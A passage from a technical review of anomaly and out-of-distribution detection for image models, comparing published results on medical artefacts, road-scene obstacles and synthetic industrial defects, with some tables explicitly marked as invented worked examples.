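| FeatureNorm | 75.1% | 52.9% | 75.3% | 74.5% |
| XOOD-M | 80.8% | 63.9% | 68.5% | 61.0% |

Projection nearly closed the gap for the Mahalanobis score and for FeatureNorm, which uses the overall size of the features. With XOOD-M, it narrowed the gap only by making detection worse for all colours. When the researchers removed ten directions instead of five, performance with the Mahalanobis score fell to 53.7% on red ink and 59.4% on the other colours.

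Finding the directions also requires example artefacts of both kinds, and a hospital may not have examples of the artefact that will cause trouble. The researchers found their directions using colour charts and applied them to ink, so the examples need not be the same kind of artefact. But the charts and the ink came from the same collection of skin photographs, and it is unclear whether directions found on charts would help with, say, a strand of blue thread.

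Their other attempt was colour jitter, which randomly changes the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training images. A light version raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score to 85.6% on red ink and 70.9% on other ink. Both scores improved, but the gap between them grew slightly. The gap shrank for a nearest-neighbour method and grew for CoP, another feature-based method. The softmax score improved on other colours but worsened on red. A heavy version also lowered the classifier's accuracy on ordinary photographs by 5.5 points. Light jitter may still be worthwhile, as long as the tester doesn't assume that it has made the detector insensitive to colour.

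### The best layer depends on the artefact

Researchers can compute the Mahalanobis score from any layer of the network, and often use the last hidden one. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, calculated it after every operation in the network and found that no single layer suited every artefact. Grey squares on chest X-rays were easiest to detect in the early layers, and squares covering 10% of the image were easier to detect than those covering 5%. A white ring was easiest to detect at a different depth. Combining the layers using weights tuned for one shape made detection of the other worse.

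They found the same with real differences between X-rays. They trained one set of models on X-rays without medical devices and tested them on X-rays with pacemakers, and trained another set on men's X-rays and tested them on women's. The table shows the AUROC for ResNet18.

| Unfamiliar images | Softmax score | Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | Mahalanobis, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays with pacemakers | 58.4% | 57.1% | 75.1% (after operation 51) |
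| X-rays of women | 57.0% | 55.6% | 72.2% (after operation 44) |

The last column is an upper limit, because the researchers chose the layer using the test anomalies. But the last hidden layer did worse than the softmax score on both, so a tester who tried only that layer might have rejected the whole method. With skin ink, too, the advantage of red disappears on some layers, so a comparison of colours should show the result for every layer.

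Anthony and Kamnitsas suggest running several detectors at different depths and flagging an image if any of them does. With four detectors and thresholds tuned on pacemakers and women's X-rays together, their balanced accuracy was 71.4%, compared with 68.1% for the best weighted combination of layers. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of normal and unfamiliar images that a detector classifies correctly. Such a system also raises more false alarms. If each of four detectors wrongly flags 5% of normal images, and their errors are independent, together they flag 18.5%.

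### Artefacts that raise a classifier's confidence

Confidence-based methods rely on the primary model being less certain when an image contains an unfamiliar artefact. To test whether this happens, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, removed rulers from 250 skin photographs and annotations from 228 breast ultrasound scans. They covered each artefact with pixels from the same image and smoothed the edges. They avoided using an image generator because it might have introduced a new artefact or changed the diagnosis.

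Comparing each image with its cleaned copy showed that an artefact can make the classifier more confident in either a correct or an incorrect diagnosis. The researchers give examples but don't say how often this happens. They suggest that an artefact may resemble a pattern associated with one of the classes in training. They also cite a mathematical result that networks of a common type can be highly confident about images far from their training data.

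For rulers, the softmax score had an AUROC of 49% on ResNet18 and 52% on VGG16, which is no better than guessing. Rulers could still be changing the classifier's confidence, because increases in some images can cancel decreases in others. A tester should therefore record the change in confidence for each image as well as the overall AUROC.

The Mahalanobis score did much better on rulers, at 77% and 73%, but was worse at telling correct diagnoses from incorrect ones. On the ultrasound scans with ResNet18, its AUROC for that task was 53%, compared with 66% for the softmax score. Anthony and Kamnitsas recommend using both, first rejecting images with unfamiliar features and then rejecting uncertain diagnoses. In their tests, this made the remaining diagnoses more accurate and left fewer images with artefacts, but it also rejected more images overall.

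Accuracy alone can hide an artefact's influence. When the researchers kept only diagnoses with high softmax scores, a larger share of the diagnoses for images with artefacts were correct only because of the artefact. These diagnoses count as correct, but the model may make mistakes at another hospital where rulers appear next to different kinds of lesion.

### Crossing colour, size, position and ROI

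Changing one property at a time can miss effects that appear only in combination, as when colour matters for small charts but not large ones. A crossed design tests every combination, so two colours, two sizes, two positions and two versions of the ROI give 16 conditions.

Colour needs the most care, because the distance between RGB values mixes hue and brightness. Halving the brightness of the average lesion colour gives (88, 58, 39), a darker brown at a distance of 112, which would count as dissimilar under Anthony and colleagues' limit. A mid-grey of (123, 123, 123) has the lesion's average brightness but none of its hue, yet it would count as similar because its distance is only 70. A test on colour photographs should therefore vary hue and brightness separately.

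The tester should include a size small enough that the detector sometimes misses the artefact. The most useful positions to compare are on the ROI and beside it, since an artefact on the ROI may hide what the primary model needs. The tester should also record the contrast between each artefact and the pixels around it, because moving an artefact changes that contrast. To vary the ROI, the tester has to retrain the primary model, either on images with an altered ROI or for a different task on the same images.

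#### A worked case

Suppose a hospital wants to test a detector for a model that recognises enlarged hearts. The tester adds a square to each of 200 ordinary X-rays in eight ways: bright or dark, covering 1% or 5% of the image, on the heart or beside it. The tester then runs the detector with primary models trained on ordinary X-rays and with others trained on X-rays with darkened hearts. For each model, the tester compares the edited X-rays with X-rays that have no square and are prepared in the same way as that model's training images. The AUROCs below are invented.

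| Square | Ordinary hearts: bright | Ordinary hearts: dark | Darkened hearts: bright | Darkened hearts: dark | Advantage of matching the heart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, beside the heart | 78% | 70% | 71% | 76% | 6.5 points |
| 1%, on the heart | 70% | 68% | 66% | 69% | 2.5 points |
| 5%, beside the heart | 93% | 91% | 91% | 92% | 1.5 points |
| 5%, on the heart | 88% | 87% | 86% | 88% | 1.5 points |

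The last column uses the same calculation as for the published heart experiment. In the first row, bright squares have an 8-point advantage with ordinary hearts, and dark squares have a 5-point advantage with darkened hearts. The average is 6.5 points, and half the difference, 1.5 points, comes from brightness alone.

If the tester had used only the larger squares, the AUROC would have been about 90% and brightness would have seemed unimportant. Using only small bright squares beside the heart would have given 78%. The hospital's actual model does worst on a small dark square on the heart, where its AUROC is 68%, and the tester should report that figure alongside the average.

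An advantage of 1.5 points could easily disappear with other patients or another training run. The tester should therefore train several models of each kind and resample by patient, keeping all eight versions of each patient's X-ray together. The tester can use a different artefact, such as a ring, to choose the detector's layer beforehand.

The hospital can then give most weight to the combinations that resemble its own artefacts. Pacemakers are bright on an X-ray and usually sit high on the chest, away from the heart, so the result for bright squares beside the heart is the most relevant to them. A plain square lacks a pacemaker's outline and wires, so the hospital still needs real X-rays with pacemakers to check whether the prediction holds.

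## Training on pasted objects to detect other objects

In Yan and Elger's 2026 comparison, the five detectors with the lowest false-positive rates had all been trained on pasted objects. This training, a form of outlier exposure, is useful only if a detector trained on pasted cows and suitcases also flags real objects of other kinds, such as a mattress on a road.

### Training a model to be uncertain

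Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2020), in *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, took a primary model trained on Cityscapes and retrained it on a mixture of street scenes and COCO photographs. They used whole photographs, without pasting anything, and left out those showing people, cars or other Cityscapes classes. On street pixels the model goes on learning the correct label. On COCO pixels it learns to spread its probability evenly over its classes. The loss is

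loss = (1 − λ) × [−log f_y] + λ × [−(1/q) Σ_j log f_j].

Here f_j is the model's probability for class j, y is the correct class of a street pixel, and q is the number of classes. The first bracket is the ordinary segmentation loss, averaged over street pixels. The second is averaged over COCO pixels and is lowest when every class has probability 1/q. The entropy, −Σ f_j log f_j, which serves as the anomaly score, is then at its highest. The weight λ was 0.9.

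Suppose the model has only three classes: road, car and person. It gives a road pixel a 90% probability of being road, so the first bracket is 0.11. It also gives a sheep pixel a 90% probability of being road and 5% each of being a car or a person, so the second bracket is 2.03. The loss is then 0.1 × 0.11 + 0.9 × 2.03 = 1.84. If training makes the sheep pixel's three probabilities equal, the second bracket falls to 1.10 and the loss to 1.00. The pixel's entropy rises from 36% of its maximum to 100%.

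With such a high weight, training does little to prevent false alarms on awkward patches of road, because the loss would rise only from 1.00 to 1.10 if the model became just as uncertain about the road pixel. Chan and colleagues expected extra false alarms and added a simple linear classifier that discards flagged regions based on their size, shape and uncertainty. They also found that methods trained on the unlabelled objects in Cityscapes instead of COCO did not generalise to Lost and Found or Fishyscapes, because those objects were too uniform.

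### From whole photographs to pasted objects

Tian, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes*, objected to training on whole COCO photographs. In most of these photographs every labelled pixel is anomalous, which makes training unstable, and the model learns about anomalies without the street context. They therefore pasted COCO cut-outs into Cityscapes scenes, which they called AnomalyMix. Each training image then contains both normal and anomalous pixels, and varying the position and size of the cut-outs gives an almost unlimited supply of images. Bevandić and colleagues had already pasted whole rectangular crops into street scenes for a similar reason.

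Their detector, PEBAL, uses energy instead of entropy. If o_j is the model's raw output for class j, before the softmax, then

energy = −log Σ_j exp(o_j).

A road pixel with outputs of 8, 1 and 0 has an energy of about −8. A sheep pixel with outputs of 1, 1 and 0 has an energy of about −1.9, which is higher because no class has a large output. The loss includes a squared penalty for street pixels with energy above one limit and pasted pixels with energy below another. PEBAL also learns an extra class for anomalies. Tian and colleagues retrained only the last block of the primary model, to protect its accuracy on ordinary streets.

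### How RPL, RbA and Mask2Anomaly differ

The three detectors in the comparison below all train on pasted COCO objects, but they change different parts of the model.

*Residual Pattern Learning for Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2022) describes RPL, which keeps the primary model frozen and trains an extra module on top of it. The module's contrastive training pushes the features of pasted and familiar pixels apart. Because the primary model does not change, its labels for ordinary streets stay almost as accurate.

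RbA and Mask2Anomaly both build on Mask2Former, a segmentation model that groups pixels into masks and classifies each mask. This produces smoother anomaly maps than scoring every pixel separately. Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues (2022) noticed in *RbA* that the parts of the model that propose masks behave like separate yes-or-no classifiers for the known classes. All of these classifiers can reject the same pixel, and RbA, short for "rejected by all", gives such pixels a high anomaly score. RbA's further training on pasted objects uses a squared penalty like PEBAL's.

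Mask2Former updates each proposed mask using only the pixels inside it, but an anomaly may lie in what the model classifies as background. *Mask2Anomaly* describes an added step that also uses the pixels outside the mask. *Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation* (2023), the earlier paper on the Mask2Anomaly detector, combines this step with contrastive training on the masks of pasted objects.

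### Pasted and inpainted training objects

De Jorge and colleagues kept each detector's original code and settings and changed only the objects it trained on. The first version trained on no anomalies, the second on pasted COCO objects, and the third on objects from the same COCO classes inpainted with POC. The fourth trained on the 25 street anomalies from the researchers' own test sets, such as wheelie bins, mattresses and tigers, also inpainted with POC. All the backgrounds came from Cityscapes.

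| Detector | Training objects | FPR95, Static | AP, Lost and Found | FPR95, Lost and Found | FPR95, RoadAnomaly21 | AP, RoadObstacle21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPL | None | 38.5% | 1.6% | 66.3% | 39.6% | 45.2% |
| | COCO, pasted | 1.2% | 58.4% | 3.2% | 18.1% | 94.3% |
| | COCO, inpainted | 0.5% | 69.2% | 1.6% | 46.8% | 92.3% |
| | Street list, inpainted | 0.7% | 74.2% | 2.7% | 26.9% | 93.6% |
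| RbA | None | 17.7% | 61.0% | 10.6% | 86.4% | 95.9% |
| | COCO, pasted | 4.0% | 70.9% | 8.7% | 5.4% | 98.2% |
| | COCO, inpainted | 3.3% | 78.9% | 3.3% | 5.0% | 98.4% |
| | Street list, inpainted | 3.4% | 76.7% | 5.4% | 4.4% | 98.4% |
| Mask2Anomaly | None | 7.4% | 36.8% | 13.9% | 3.9% | 73.6% |
| | COCO, pasted | 2.2% | 64.5% | 13.1% | 3.3% | 94.8% |
| | COCO, inpainted | 2.1% | 73.0% | 9.2% | 8.4% | 96.0% |
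| | Street list, inpainted | 3.1% | 68.8% | 11.4% | 2.1% | 95.3% |

Training on pasted objects also helps models detect real ones. Pasted COCO objects raised AP on Lost and Found by 10 to 57 points, even though that dataset's obstacles include pallets, which have no COCO class. The primary models' accuracy on Cityscapes changed by at most 0.2 points in any version.

Inpainting the same COCO classes raised AP on Lost and Found by another 8 to 11 points. For RPL, it also raised AP on Fishyscapes Static from 89.6% to 95.1%. But on RoadAnomaly21, RPL's AP fell from 78.3% to 68.0% and its FPR95 rose to 46.8%, worse than with no anomaly training. Mask2Anomaly's FPR95 on that set more than doubled, while RbA's hardly changed.

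De Jorge and colleagues suggest that realistic training objects help less on RoadAnomaly21 because its scenes differ so much from Cityscapes. That may be part of the reason, but the older RoadAnomaly set also differs greatly from Cityscapes and shares about 32 photographs with RoadAnomaly21. On that older set, inpainting improved RPL, raising AP from 59.2% to 64.2% and lowering FPR95 from 27.1% to 21.4%. A difference in scenery cannot easily explain opposite results on two such similar sets. If the RoadAnomaly21 results come from its 10 public validation images, one or two difficult photographs could explain them.

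#### What the comparison leaves mixed

Pasted and inpainted COCO objects have the same class names but differ in more than the insertion method. The generator draws new instances of each class and matches their lighting to the street. POC also puts every object except birds on the road, while AnomalyMix can paste objects anywhere in the image. The obstacles in Lost and Found lie on the road, so some of the gain there may come from training on objects placed on the road. A tester could check this by pasting COCO cut-outs at the positions and sizes used in POC.

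The two inpainted versions use the same generator and the same rule for placing objects, so they differ mainly in the choice of classes. Neither list was always best. The street list gave RPL a higher AP on Lost and Found, but the COCO list was better for the other two detectors. De Jorge and colleagues conclude that the methods are "somewhat robust" to the choice of classes. Their table gives one result per combination, so differences of a few points could also come from variation between training runs.

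### Changing the streets as well

Liu and colleagues, who built ClimaOoD, changed both the streets and the objects in the training images. They trained four detectors on their generated images and tested them on four sets of real anomalies. The fourth detector, UNO, adds a class for anomalies to the model's ordinary classes. The table shows AP with the original training data and then with ClimaOoD.

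| Detector | Lost and Found | RoadAnomaly | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPL | 70.6% → 75.9% | 71.6% → 78.9% | 88.5% → 91.1% | 96.7% → 97.5% |
| RbA | 78.3% → 81.3% | 88.6% → 90.5% | 89.4% → 91.3% | 98.4% → 98.0% |
| Mask2Anomaly | 69.5% → 74.2% | 80.1% → 83.7% | 95.5% → 95.0% | 92.8% → 95.3% |
| UNO | 74.5% → 80.1% | 87.2% → 89.8% | 90.3% → 92.0% | 80.1% → 84.4% |

AP rose in 14 of the 16 cases, by 2.9 points on average across all 16 (the paper's summary gives 3.25%). FPR95 also improved in 14 cases. Both exceptions were for RPL, on Lost and Found and on RoadObstacle21.

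Liu and colleagues tested how much the variety of scenes contributes by comparing training sets that they describe as equal in size. On RoadAnomaly21, using only clear city streets from ClimaOoD raised RPL's AP from 88.5% to 89.8%, and using every kind of scene raised it to 91.1%. About half the gain therefore came without new weather or new kinds of road. RbA's AP followed a similar pattern on RoadAnomaly21 but fell slightly with each step on RoadObstacle21. Liu and colleagues attribute the small changes on RoadObstacle21 to its objects being smaller than those in their generated images.

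The starting figures weaken the comparison. RPL's original results on Lost and Found, an AP of 70.6% and an FPR95 of 2.5%, match those in Yan and Elger's table, so they may come from an earlier publication rather than from retraining under the same conditions. De Jorge and colleagues report an AP about 12 points lower for RPL with pasted COCO objects on both Lost and Found and RoadAnomaly, a gap larger than any of the gains. A convincing comparison would retrain both versions several times with the same code.

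### Inpainted anomalies for object detectors

An anomaly segmentation model scores every pixel, but an object detector can fail to draw a box around an unfamiliar object. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues therefore added an anomaly class to ordinary object detectors and trained them to draw boxes around inpainted objects (*Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, 2026).

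ChatGPT supplied 90 classes of objects that would be unusual in a street, from armadillos to printers. Stable Diffusion drew these in place of familiar objects or on empty road. An open-vocabulary object detector, which looks for whatever the user names, then checked each result and drew a tight box around the new object. The main training set has 15,604 inpainted objects in 10,702 images from NuImages, a collection of street photographs.

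For the benchmark by Nekrasov and colleagues, they added Cityscapes to the training data and submitted three models. Their best instance AP was 57.6% on RoadObstacle21, 29.4% on RoadAnomaly21 and 39.2% on Fishyscapes. The strongest earlier entry, which used an open-vocabulary object detector without further training, scored 48.5%, 22.7% and 22.7% respectively.

They also varied the share of inpainted images while keeping the total number of images the same. The results below are instance AP for a model with a small ResNet-50 backbone.

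| Inpainted images kept | Familiar objects | Lost and Found | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4% | 5.2% | 2.4% | 12.0% |
| 25% | 40.0% | 29.9% | 26.1% | 46.4% |
| 50% | 39.9% | 30.4% | 26.2% | 48.2% |
| 100% | 38.7% | 32.2% | 26.0% | 48.7% |

A quarter of the images produced most of the benefit and barely reduced performance on familiar objects. Accurate boxes mattered far more than the number of anomalies. Instance AP on RoadObstacle21 was 46.9% with boxes redrawn tightly around the inpainted objects, but only 1.3% with the original boxes. The checks also showed that 1,307 of the 9,952 cars meant to be replaced had come out as cars again. Restoring the original cars and their labels raised AP for cars from 51.0% to 54.7%.

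Longer training improved detection of familiar objects but worsened detection of real anomalies. Over three runs of the ResNet-50 model, average instance AP on Lost and Found fell from 36.1% after the first pass through the training data to 27.5% after the fourth. Meanwhile, AP on familiar objects rose from about 34% to 41%. The model may have been learning details particular to the inpainted objects, though the researchers did not test this. They compared training settings on the real test sets, so the final scores may be slightly too high.

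### Overlap between training and test objects

Researchers often describe their test objects as unseen without saying in what sense. In their entropy paper, Chan and colleagues state that training included none of the test objects, because the training and test objects came from separate datasets. That rules out the same individual dog, but COCO contains other dogs, and the researchers removed only photographs with Cityscapes classes. Tian and colleagues go further and say that the types of anomaly in training and testing do not overlap. This is hard to accept for Fishyscapes Static, since all 12 of its classes are also COCO classes.

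The POC results suggest that the overlap matters less than one might fear. The street list includes only seven of the 12 classes in Static, yet RPL's AP was 94.4% with that list and 95.1% with the inpainted COCO classes. RbA's AP was 77.2% and 77.6%. On POC's own test sets, the street list matches the test classes exactly, but this did not reliably help either:

| RPL's training objects | AP, Cityscapes version of POC | AP, Indian streets | AP, night and bad weather |
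|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, pasted | 88.4% | 78.7% | 65.4% |
| COCO, inpainted | 94.3% | 90.0% | 81.2% |
| Street list, inpainted | 93.2% | 85.8% | 85.7% |

De Jorge and colleagues suggest that COCO's greater variety, with 80 classes against 25, makes up for the weaker match. COCO probably adds closer to 70 new classes, because it includes cars, people and others that Cityscapes already has. Ten of the 25 street anomalies, including dogs, sheep and suitcases, are also COCO classes, so neither list provides a test on entirely new classes.

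Ilyas and colleagues tested the effect of the overlap more directly. They found that 20 of their 90 training classes occur in the real test sets, removed those and retrained. Since this also left fewer anomalies to train on, they made a comparison version that instead removed 20 classes absent from the test sets. For the ResNet-50 model, instance AP on Lost and Found was 32.0% with all the classes, 30.5% without the 20 overlapping ones and 31.5% without the 20 non-overlapping ones. For the open-vocabulary model, the corresponding figures were 29.2%, 25.6% and 25.1%.

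The second model lost as much when the removed classes were irrelevant to the test as when they were relevant, which suggests that reduced variety caused the loss. The first lost one point more when they were relevant, but results on Lost and Found varied by about that much between training runs. However, neither model was new to the removed classes. The ResNet-50 model started from weights trained on COCO, where it had learned to draw boxes around sheep and dogs, and the other had trained on several larger collections. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a class is missing from the inpainted images, but gives little evidence about what happens when it is missing from all earlier training.

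Excluding a class from training requires removing its objects from the images as well as their boxes. In another version, Ilyas and colleagues left objects from the 20 overlapping classes in the images without boxes. Instance AP on RoadAnomaly21 fell from 26.0% to 20.0% for the ResNet-50 model and from 29.3% to 20.1% for the open-vocabulary one, because the models learned to treat those objects as background. An unlabelled dog in an ordinary street photograph could have the same effect.

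### Shared insertion methods

A detector trained and tested on pasted objects may score well partly because it recognises the edges left by pasting. Yan and Elger suspected something similar when they attributed high scores on Static to its resemblance to the training images. Yet RPL and RbA both had a higher AP on Static when trained on inpainted objects than on pasted ones. If recognising pasted edges were the main advantage, training on pasted objects should have produced the higher scores. However, POC also blends its objects into the scene with a soft mask, so inpainted and pasted training images may still share some traces.

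POC's own test sets may overstate the benefit of training on inpainted objects, because the same generator made the training and test objects. Changing from pasted to inpainted COCO objects in training raised RPL's AP by 5.9 points on the Cityscapes version of POC, 5.5 points on Static, and 10.8 points on the real objects of Lost and Found. The improvement therefore doesn't require a shared generator, though sharing one may still add to the score on POC.

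#### Varying the blending

Varying the seam around pasted objects during training should make it a less useful clue for the detector. Dwibedi, Misra and Hebert introduced this idea in *Cut, Paste and Learn* (2017) to find particular grocery products in kitchens. They cut the products out of photographs taken from many angles, pasted them onto random indoor backgrounds and trained an object detector on the resulting images. They tested it on real photographs of kitchens containing 11 of the products.

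| Blending in the training images | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| None | 65.9% |
| Gaussian blur | 68.9% |
| Poisson blending | 58.4% |
| A mixture of blends | 72.4% |
| Each scene repeated with different blends | 73.7% |

The last row is almost 8 points above no blending. Repeating a scene keeps the bottle, its position and its label the same while the edge changes, so memorising one kind of edge does little to help the network. Most of the improvement came from mixing the blends, and repeating the scenes added only 1.3 points. Poisson blending was harmful by itself but useful as part of the mixture. Kassel and Werman's later results for the first three treatments are within a point of these.

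Dwibedi and colleagues gained another 2.5 points by also pasting in products that the detector was not supposed to find, so a pasted edge no longer meant that a target was present. The equivalent for outlier exposure would be to paste cars and people into the training scenes with their ordinary labels.

However, the products in the kitchen test had all appeared in training, so the object detector could learn a better clue than the seam, such as the colours of one brand of cola. An anomaly detector has no single appearance to learn, so varied blending may help it less. The kitchen results support trying the method, but they do not show that it improves detection of unknown objects.

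#### Holding out classes and insertion methods

A tester can measure both kinds of overlap by leaving some classes and one insertion method out of training. Suppose a detector trains on half the classes, pasted with hard and feathered edges. The tester then inserts objects from both halves into new scenes, some with feathered edges and some by inpainting. The invented figures below show the share of objects the detector flagged at one threshold.

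| | Feathered edge, used in training | Inpainted, not used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Classes used in training | 90% | 70% |
| Classes left out | 84% | 66% |

The new insertion method lowers this detector's score by 20 points for the trained classes and 18 for the others, while new classes lower it by only 6 points with the old method and 4 with the new one. Training on more insertion methods would therefore help it more than training on more classes. The tester should match the objects in the four groups for size and position, and report the 66% as the result for unfamiliar objects. Counting how often the detector flags pasted cars and people, scored in the same way, would show whether even that figure is partly due to the editing.

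## Training on one synthetic defect to detect another

Factories and hospitals usually have plenty of normal images but few examples of any particular fault or disease. Many of their detectors are therefore trained on synthetic defects, which researchers make by editing normal images, but must find real faults that look different. *A Survey on Industrial Anomaly Synthesis* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reviews 64 ways of making such defects. Some edit images by fixed rules, some disturb the features inside a network, and the rest use image generators that are either trained on the product or steered with text and reference images. Rule-based editing needs no trained generator and is the easiest to control, so it suits experiments on how well a detector trained on one defect finds another.

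### Four ways to make a defect

Li, Sohn and colleagues (2021), in *CutPaste*, cut a small rectangle out of a normal image, sometimes rotate it or change its colours slightly, and paste it at a random position in the same image. A network g then learns to label the original image 0 and the edited one 1:

loss = average over normal images x of [CE(g(x), 0) + CE(g(CutPaste(x)), 1)].

CE is the cross-entropy, which is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability. A variant called CutPaste-Scar uses a long, thin strip instead of a larger rectangle. In the version with the best results, the network classifies each image as normal, patch or strip.

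After training, Li and colleagues keep only the network's features, not its classifications. They fit a single Gaussian to the features of normal images and score a new image by its Mahalanobis distance from that distribution, treating all normal images as one class. The detector can therefore flag a real fault even if the network wouldn't classify it as a pasted patch, as long as its features differ from those of normal products.

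Foreign patch interpolation (FPI) takes the patch from another normal image and mixes it into the same place in the first one. Schlüter, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Synthetic Anomalies for Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection and Localization*, describe the mixing as linear, so for each pixel in the patch

new pixel = (1 − α) × original pixel + α × foreign pixel.

The interpolation factor α, which lies between 0 and 1, is also the training label for every pixel in the patch. Pixels outside the patch have the label 0. Suppose a pixel in the patch has a brightness of 100 in the original image and 180 in the other, and α is 0.25. The new brightness is 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 180 = 120, and the label is 0.25. The network learns to predict these labels, and its prediction is used directly as the anomaly score.

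Schlüter and colleagues object that nobody can work out α from the edited image alone. A foreign pixel with a brightness of 140 and an α of 0.5 would also give 120, but its label would be 0.5. If both pixels had a brightness of 100, mixing them would change nothing, but the label would be above 0.

Poisson image interpolation (PII) puts the patch in the same place and uses the same kind of label, but inserts the patch by Poisson blending, which removes the visible seam. Schlüter and colleagues' method, Natural Synthetic Anomalies (NSA), also uses Poisson blending, but it resizes the patch first, moves it to another part of the product, and often adds two or three more.

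NSA's label depends on how much each pixel changed. In the version with the best results, unchanged pixels have the label 0, and for the others

label = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(d − d₀))),

where d is the change in brightness, averaged over the colour channels. For bottles, the researchers set d₀ to 24 and k to 1/12, so a change from 100 to 120 gives a label of 0.42. For screws, with a d₀ of 3 and a k of 1, the same change gives a label of almost 1. They chose these values by looking at the images, and used a higher d₀ for products that naturally vary more.

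| Method | Source of the patch | Position | Blending | Training label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CutPaste | The same image | Random | None | 1 for the whole edited image |
| FPI | Another normal image | Unchanged | Weighted average | α for each pixel in the patch |
| PII | Another normal image | Unchanged | Poisson | The interpolation factor for each pixel in the patch |
| NSA | Another normal image, resized | Random, but overlapping the product | Poisson | Based on how much each pixel changed |

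### From pasted shapes to real faults

Li and colleagues worked mainly with MVTec AD, a public collection of photographs of ten kinds of object, such as bottles and screws, and five materials, such as carpet and wood. Each of these 15 categories has between 60 and 391 normal images for training. The test images show normal examples and examples with real faults.

The CutPaste paper tests whether the method generalises by pasting shapes not used in training onto normal images. The shapes were handwritten digits, squares, ellipses and hearts. The digits were filled with a random colour, and the other shapes with either a random colour or part of an unrelated photograph. The paper compares the three-class CutPaste model with one trained to detect Cutout, an edit that blanks out a rectangle in grey. The table shows the AUROC of each model.

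| Test | Trained on blanked-out patches | Trained on CutPaste |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, random colour | 52.3% | 96.1% |
| Squares, random colour | 90.6% | 98.4% |
| Hearts, random colour | 87.5% | 97.9% |
| Hearts, filled from photographs | 80.7% | 99.0% |
| Average of all seven pasted tests | 81.5% | 98.3% |
| Real faults in MVTec AD | 71.3% | 95.2% |

The model trained on blank rectangles did best on plain coloured squares, which most resemble its training defect, and scored close to chance on digits. CutPaste's scores varied by only about three points across all shapes and fillings. But every test shape was a pasted patch, so a detector could find them all by their edges.

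The real faults have no pasted edges, so the 95.2% is much better evidence that the training carries over. It hides large differences between products, though. Li and colleagues also trained separate models on patches and on strips, and the better choice depended on the product:

| Product | Patches only | Strips only | Both, as separate classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet | 67.9% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
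| Screw | 54.4% | 83.7% | 86.3% |
| Capsule | 87.9% | 95.3% | 96.2% |
| Cable | 87.1% | 78.8% | 80.6% |
| Pill | 93.4% | 85.8% | 92.4% |
| All 15 products | 90.9% | 93.5% | 95.2% |

On carpet, changing the shape of the training patch changed the result by 27 points. The tests on pasted shapes did not reveal this sensitivity. Training on both shapes worked best on average, but on cables it was more than six points worse than training on patches alone. Merging patches and strips into a single class gave an average of 94.3%, so most of the benefit came from the variety of defects rather than from the third class.

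A high score on real faults does not prove that a network learned to find them from synthetic defects. EfficientNet, pretrained on ImageNet, had an AUROC of 94.5% on the same faults before any training on synthetic defects. Further training on CutPaste raised this to 96.6%. The gain was large for pills, from 81.9% to 91.3%, but with features from a different layer, the AUROC for screws fell from 92.0% to 86.6%. An experiment on transfer therefore needs a baseline detector with no training on synthetic defects.

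### What blending and placement contribute

Schlüter and colleagues trained the same network on all four kinds of defect and tested it on MVTec AD. To make the comparison fairer, they used similar patch sizes for every method and kept the patches on the product. Three of the four researchers had helped develop FPI and PII, so their versions of those two methods are probably faithful. In this comparison, CutPaste also scores each pixel instead of relying on feature distances.

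| Training defect | Objects | Materials | All 15 products |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPI | 81.6% | 82.4% | 81.9% |
| CutPaste | 85.6% | 82.4% | 84.5% |
| PII | 87.7% | 91.2% | 88.9% |
| NSA, every changed pixel labelled 1 | 95.6% | 96.4% | 95.9% |
| NSA, labels based on the size of the change | 96.5% | 98.6% | 97.2% |

Comparing FPI with PII gives the clearest test of blending, because both leave the patch in the same position and use the same kind of label. PII's Poisson blending raised the average AUROC by seven points and improved the result for all 15 products except capsules and hazelnuts. The researchers give standard errors over five training runs for NSA but none for FPI or PII, so the smaller differences between products could be due to chance.

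Moving from PII to the simpler version of NSA added another seven points, but resizing, position, the number of patches and the labels all changed together. In a separate experiment, NSA with CutPaste's rules for choosing patches had an AUROC of only 91.4%, and its AUROC for screws fell from 90.2% to 56.3%. Cutting the patches as groups of ellipses instead of rectangles hardly mattered, with an average of 97.0%. The size, number and position of the patches therefore matter a good deal even when the blending stays the same.

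Schlüter and colleagues conclude that synthetic defects should be as realistic and diverse as possible. Their results support this on average, but CutPaste, with its obvious edges, did better than FPI and scored 100% on bottles, compared with 97.7% for the best version of NSA. Part of NSA's advantage over published results may come from choosing its settings separately for each product, whereas Li and colleagues used the same training settings for all 15 products.

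How the detector uses its training also matters. The CutPaste detector in this comparison scored 84.5%, while Li and colleagues' patch-only version, which measures feature distances, scored 90.9%. The two experiments differ in other ways, but a network that directly predicts "pasted" or "not pasted" has more opportunity to specialise in pasted patches.

#### Chest X-rays

The gap between the methods was much larger on chest X-rays. Schlüter and colleagues trained separate models on X-rays of healthy men and women, then tested them on X-rays showing various diseases. CutPaste had an AUROC of 59.8% for men and 56.2% for women, while NSA with labels based directly on the change in brightness reached 93.4% and 93.0%. A tester who had seen only the bottle results would have expected CutPaste to do far better.

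NSA's mistakes show that this kind of training doesn't teach a model what a doctor would mark as disease. When a patient had an enlarged heart, the model marked only the parts that extended beyond the normal outline, whereas the radiologist had marked the whole heart. On another X-ray, it responded more strongly to tubes than to the disease. The model correctly flagged the tubes as unusual, since the healthy training images had none, but they were not what the doctor was looking for.

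On factory products, NSA missed some very small faults on capsules, hazelnuts, screws and wood, and raised false alarms on cables and carpet. It detected missing transistors but did not mark the whole area where the part should have been. It also located some faults that looked nothing like its training patches, such as white writing on hazelnuts and stains on tiles.

### When real faults look different

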